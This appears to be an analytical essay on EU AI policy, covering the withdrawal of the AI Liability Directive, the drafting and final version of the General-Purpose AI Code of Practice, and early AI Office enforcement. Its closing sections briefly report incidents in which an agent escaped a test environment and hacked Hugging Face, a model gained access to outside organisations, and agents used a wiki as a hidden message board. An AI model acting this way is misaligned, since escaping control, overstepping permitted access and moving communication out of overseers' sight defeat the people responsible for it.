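On 18 February, IMCO voted to keep working on liability rules (Kroet, 2025, *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*). But on 20 May it adopted, by 32 votes to 15, an opinion rejecting the proposal itself (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*).

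The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025. The formal notice, the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October. It does not include a 2008 proposal on equal treatment that had also been on the February list and that the Commission described as blocked. Being on the February list therefore did not guarantee withdrawal, and the liability directive might have survived if more governments and members of Parliament had fought for it.

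Parliament could still have challenged the withdrawal before the EU Court of Justice. Its Legal Affairs Committee rejected that idea on 3 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

### The case for dropping it

Euronews' *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules* quotes Złotowski calling the directive "premature and unnecessary". He thought the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive were enough, the Commission had too little concrete data, and another law could harm innovation. Andreas Schwab, from the same party as Voss, wanted to concentrate on the AI Act and revisit liability in two years. The German liberal Svenja Hahn went further, calling the text "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic", according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a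 long way from achieving unanimity*.

They had a point about overlap where AI causes physical harm. The Commission's own example is a street-cleaning robot that hits a pram and injures the child. The parents can sue the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive without proving that anyone was careless. They would need the AI Liability Directive only if the robot worked properly and the cleaning company had misused it, or if they wanted to sue the company as well.

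Governments had more technical complaints, and some of these conflicted. Belgium found the system "too complicated for victims" given what they would gain, and would have preferred special rules for AI inside the Product Liability Directive. Czechia feared that the new rules would overshadow national ones that serve victims better because they require no proof of fault. Denmark wanted to cover only high-risk systems, so that suppliers of other systems would not feel pressed to adopt expensive safeguards. A text that gave victims more to satisfy Belgium would have worried Denmark, which helps to explain why the Commission did not expect an agreement.

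Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would itself have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*. Although the proposal was meant to harmonise national law, it set only a minimum standard, so countries could keep or adopt rules more favourable to claimants. It also left the meaning of fault, the types of damage and the standard of proof to national law. Mindy Duffourc, a law scholar, argues in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* that it thereby ignored the basic problem that it may be unclear whether anyone was at fault when a medical AI system is opaque. Duffourc expects national courts to adapt their existing rules.

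### The case for keeping it

Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He told Kroet that it meant "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech", and that a patchwork of 27 national systems would suffocate European start-ups. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) develops the argument. A large American company can pay lawyers in every member state, while a small European one that wants to sell abroad may not be able to. On this view, removing a European law makes the rules more complicated, because the national laws remain.

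Voss was right that the 27 systems remain, but he overstated what the directive would have done about them, because a company would still have needed advice on fault and damages in each country. The economic estimates are also a weak basis for the argument. In 2022 the European Commission expected the directive to add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner cited a figure of up to €498.3 billion by 2030 in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025), but that was for an overhaul of the whole civil liability regime, which the directive did not propose.

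The argument about compensating victims is better. The Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy, damaged reputations or purely financial losses, which are the harms people might expect from automated decisions on jobs, loans and insurance. Companies cannot claim under it either, so if the cleaning robot hits a small firm's van, the firm has to rely on national law. Some supporters also worried about chatbots after a study for Parliament warned that large language models might fall outside product liability, although the European Commission said plainly that a general-purpose model counts as a product. Even then, the directive does not cover the damage to someone's honour if a chatbot falsely tells people that they are a criminal.

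Victims also lose bargaining power. Most people who might sue a company will settle or give up long before a judgment. A claimant who can credibly ask a judge to open the company's records has something to negotiate with. Without that threat, the company can refuse to pay or offer a small sum in exchange for silence. Frattone warned in the Verfassungsblog article that a lack of clear rules and information could discourage lawsuits and lead to opaque settlements that hide who was responsible, and she concluded that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. This seems right, and it suggests that the disclosure rule was a greater loss than the presumption, since a person with no evidence of fault can't use a presumption that requires such evidence.

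The directive's supporters also felt that the Commission had broken a bargain. Voss and Brando Benifei, a centre-left Italian who had helped to lead Parliament's work on the AI Act, wrote to the Commission on 7 April 2025, according to Nannini. They said negotiators had dropped safeguards from the Act on the promise that the liability directive would cover them. If so, the Act's supporters made concessions to its critics and did not get what they were promised in return. Marques da Silva's *Will loss of AI-specific liability rules leave victims without redress?* quotes Benifei describing the directive as "light legislation that can create a common minimum standard".

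### How much outside pressure explains

Vance criticised European regulation in Paris, and the Commission published its list that evening. Many people connected the two. Benifei said that pressure was coming from "global allies" as well as industry. Nannini reads the timing as a sign of a deliberate move towards American priorities.

The speech can't explain much. The Commission is unlikely to have compiled a list of 37 proposals, from aviation to fisheries, in an afternoon. More importantly, the directive was in trouble before Donald Trump won the election in November 2024. That July, Euronews reported that little progress was likely before 2025. On 24 October, *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU's AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) described several governments questioning why the law should exist. *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi,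 2024) reported that at a Council meeting on 11 November, a large share of governments saw no added value in the directive, and that France, Italy and Denmark were especially vocal in trying to stop it.

Industry's influence is harder to rule out. Technology lobbyists had argued that the Product Liability Directive already dealt with the problem, and governments opposed to the AI Liability Directive said much the same, though that doesn't show who persuaded whom. Belgium complained that victims would gain too little, which certainly wasn't the technology industry's position.

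The stalled talks don't fully explain the withdrawal either. The Commission had let some proposals on its list sit for more than a decade, whereas this one was less than two and a half years old, and governments had spent much of that time waiting for the AI Act. The Commission had updated it only seven months earlier. Poland, which chaired the Council in early 2025, was interested in continuing. Nannini also reports that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, publicly defended the directive on the day his colleagues decided to drop it. The most plausible account is that opposition from governments made the directive easy to abandon, and the Commission's new enthusiasm for simplification determined the timing. American pressure may have strengthened that enthusiasm, but there is little sign that it was necessary.

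### What victims have instead

Member states must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after that date, so claims over older AI systems still fall under the 1985 rules, which were not written with software in mind. A government that misses the deadline can harm claimants, because a directive, unlike the AI Act, does not normally let one private party sue another until national law implements it. Judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

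A study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee in July 2025 recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, meaning that providers or deployers would pay even if they had been careful. They could escape liability only in narrow cases such as force majeure (Inside Privacy, *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*). This would remove the need to prove fault, but businesses had told the Commission in its 2021 consultation that strict liability was disproportionate.

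Virkkunen said in 2025 that new liability rules were unlikely before the AI Act was fully in place, according to IPWatchdog. The AI Omnibus has since pushed the last of the high-risk rules back to August 2028. If the Commission waits for those rules to apply, people with claims that product liability does not cover will depend on national law until at least then.

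## The third draft of the Code of Practice and the dispute over which risks are compulsory

The AI Act sets out the duties of general-purpose model providers in a few paragraphs. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act doesn't specify how thorough an evaluation must be or when a risk is low enough to accept.

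The Code of Practice fills in such details. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that even following the Code would not be "conclusive evidence of compliance".

### Who drafted it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the text. The AI Office chose them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, on condition that they had no financial interests in the outcome. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They sent 336 submissions on the second draft. Model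 providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, who planned to add workshops for civil society in the last round.

The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, about three weeks later than first expected, and participants had until 30 March to comment. It contained two commitments for all providers, on documentation and copyright, and sixteen more for providers of models with systemic risk.

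The chairs added a Model Documentation Form, which marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream" companies that build products on the model. Downstream companies get their items without asking, while authorities have to request theirs and give a legal basis. Most open-source models are exempt.

The chairs also removed the key performance indicators, which would have given supervisors something specific to check under each commitment. LexisNexis (2025) described the change as a shift from prescriptive rules to expectations about results. This lets providers adopt better methods as they appear, but makes it harder to show that a provider has done too little.

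### From framework to release

Most of the sixteen extra commitments concern how a provider decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose a company is training a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

1. **Framework.** The company adopts a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess and reduce risks. For each compulsory risk it defines tiers, including one that it considers unacceptable.
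2. **Identification.** It selects the risks that are serious enough to examine further. Cyber offence has to be among them.
3. **Analysis.** It estimates how severe and how likely the harm is, using evaluations of the model and outside information. It might let the model attack a test network.
4. **Acceptance decision.** It compares the results with the limits in its framework and decides whether to continue developing the model, release it or use it.
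5. **Mitigation.** It adds safeguards until the risk is acceptable, for example by training the model to refuse requests for attacks. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, against well-resourced criminals and insiders. The draft counted AI systems among the possible insiders.
6. **External assessment.** Before the release, independent assessors examine the risks too, unless the model qualifies as sufficiently safe. Afterwards the company helps outsiders to explore it further.

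The company then sends the AI Office a report with its results and its reasons for releasing the model. The weak point is the first step, where the company sets its own limits, because a lenient framework would make every later step easier to pass. The draft required publication only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public might not find out that a framework was lenient.

### Which risks a provider had to assess

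The draft divided risks into two lists. Every provider of a model with systemic risk had to assess the four in Appendix 1.1. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, an example that the evaluation non-profit wrote for an imaginary developer, uses the same four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model that helps someone to make a weapon;
- cyber offence;
- loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system;
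- harmful manipulation.

Appendix 1.2 listed further risks "for potential consideration", including those to privacy, non-discrimination and democratic processes. Fortune reported in March 2025 that an official summary of the changes described these risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". Earlier drafts had been stricter, and the final code partly reversed the loosening.

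| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Threats to democracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, November 2024 | Compulsory | Compulsory, including disinformation |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Compulsory | Compulsory as part of large-scale manipulation |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional, except where they fall under harmful manipulation |
| Final code, July 2025 | Provider must consider whether it is systemic | Same, and harmful manipulation stays compulsory |

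The drafters had two reasons for making some risks optional. First, the Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A biased hiring tool doesn't need such a model, whereas an AI system that escapes human control probably does. Second, the drafters thought that other rules dealt better with the optional risks, and named the Act's own provisions on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

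The second reason is the weaker one. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, goes through these laws one by one. The AI Act's rules on systems bind the company that builds the product, which usually can't retrain the underlying model. Under the draft, that company would not have learned by default what the model's developer had done to detect bias in the training data. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers a few designated gatekeepers and requires no assessment of fundamental rights. The GDPR applies to some models, but regulators decide case by case which ones. A developer that only sells access to its model to other businesses could fall outside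 most of these laws.

### The negotiators' letter

On 25 March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen in protest. Benifei and Voss signed, as did Svenja Hahn, who had seen no need for the liability directive, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council during Spain's presidency. They wrote that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention" of their agreement, and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

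The negotiators' main legal argument was that the drafters had confused the question of which models fall under the Act's stricter rules with the question of which systemic risks providers must then assess. The stricter rules cover models above the computing threshold and any others that the Commission designates, partly because of their reach. On the negotiators' reading, capabilities matter for designating a model, but its provider must then assess every systemic risk the model may pose, including risks to fundamental rights.

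The Act doesn't support such a clean separation. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which the negotiators left out when they quoted it. So the drafters were right to ask whether a risk comes from a model's capabilities.

But their answer was hard to defend. The same definition names fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble gives discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to democratic processes as examples. "Specific" also can't mean that weaker models don't pose the risk, because the drafters made cyber offence a compulsory risk even though a fairly weak model can help a criminal write malware. It must mean something like "substantially worse in very capable models", and some discrimination may fit that description. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more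 prejudiced against its speakers. This is one finding about one dialect, but it is a good reason to make providers check for it.

The negotiators therefore had the stronger argument about the outcome, though not about the supposed confusion. *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, an analysis from Chair AI Regulation, also found the Act's definition ambiguous, and its title raises the question of whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. The third draft would not have protected providers who did, because it stated that a gap in the Code did not release anyone from the duty to assess systemic risks. A company could have left discrimination out of its risk assessment in good faith and still broken the law.

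Benifei met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter and came away optimistic. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline, and he got part of what he wanted. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories have to list possible risks from broad categories, including fundamental rights and societal well-being. They then decide which of these are systemic, and one criterion is still whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The four risks from the third draft remain compulsory. A provider now has to consider discrimination but can still conclude that it isn't a systemic risk of its model.

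### External assessors and smaller developers

Industry's main complaint about the safety section was that it required signatories to get external assessments. Companies pointed out that the Act's preamble allows internal or external testing, as appropriate. They also argued that few outsiders are qualified to assess such risks and that the science is immature, so the money might be better spent elsewhere.

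The legal point is correct, though it matters less in a voluntary code. The shortage of assessors was real, but a requirement creates demand for them. The case for outside assessment is that a company about to launch an expensive product has an interest in finding it safe. CDT welcomed the requirement but pointed out that assessors only had to examine the risks the provider had identified, so nobody had to check whether it had missed one.

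The final code kept external evaluation in a narrower form. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the requirement is in Appendix 3.5 and concerns evaluations of the model, whereas the third draft had asked for assessments of systemic risk more generally. A signatory can skip external evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The AI Office has since held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators need to be.

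Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, objected to the compulsory list for a different reason. Its comments on the draft, *EU AI Act*, argued that the list of four risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers, and that companies should focus on more immediate concerns than the state of the technology years ahead. The first worry was somewhat overstated, because the safety section applied only to models with systemic risk, which the drafters expected to be few. They also wanted anyone who modifies such a model to be responsible only for the modification. The second argument looks weaker now, because sixteen months later an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

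### Copyright

EU law lets companies copy works that they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has reserved the right to do so. For works online, the reservation has to be machine-readable. The copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* turned this into instructions for providers:

- They must not get around paywalls or similar barriers, and must make "reasonable efforts" to keep their crawlers off sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as pirate sites.
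- Their crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers which pages to avoid. For other machine-readable reservations, "best efforts" are enough.
- If they use a dataset that someone else collected without permission from rights holders, they must make reasonable efforts to find out whether that crawler obeyed robots.txt. They don't have to check individual works.
- They must reduce the risk that products built on their models repeatedly generate infringing material.

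Publishers, musicians and other rights holders considered this too weak, with good reason. Under this wording, a company can make reasonable efforts and still train on pirated books. Whoever runs a website controls its robots.txt file, so a photographer can't use it to protect a picture that a newspaper has put online. Developers replied, fairly, that nobody can clear the rights to billions of pages one at a time, and that robots.txt is the one signal nearly all crawlers can already read.

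The drafters made the final copyright chapter stricter by removing the "efforts" wording for pirate sites and machine-readable reservations, and by requiring technical safeguards against infringing output, whether repeated or not. But they deleted the measure on datasets collected by others. This is a considerable loss for rights holders, since a developer can buy or download data that it would not have been allowed to crawl itself.

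### Who signed, and what the AI Office has done

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic agreed to sign the Code, while Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, when the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office can demand documents, test models and order a provider to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a provider can be fined just for giving a misleading answer to a request for information (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern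 mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before ordering measures, the Commission normally lets the provider propose its own, which the Commission can then make binding.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the office asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to external evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Some had never published the required summary of their training data.

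The first serious cases concern the incident at Hugging Face and tests in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also filed an incident report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay", but the Commission would not say when this one had arrived. Its spokesperson told providers that it was "high time" to get their house in order.

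These incidents involve cyber offence and loss of control, two of the four risks that the third draft made it compulsory to assess. They support the drafters' decision to put those risks first, but not their decision to make discrimination optional, because a provider can assess it as well.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies. The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents.

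The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use, and that this requirement would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Its position is strongest if the companies were already selling the models in the EU when the tests went wrong, and weakest for an internal prototype. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a code whose safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), treats evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle". That makes it awkward for them to argue that testing is outside the AI Office's remit, though a voluntary code can't give the Commission powers that the Act withholds.
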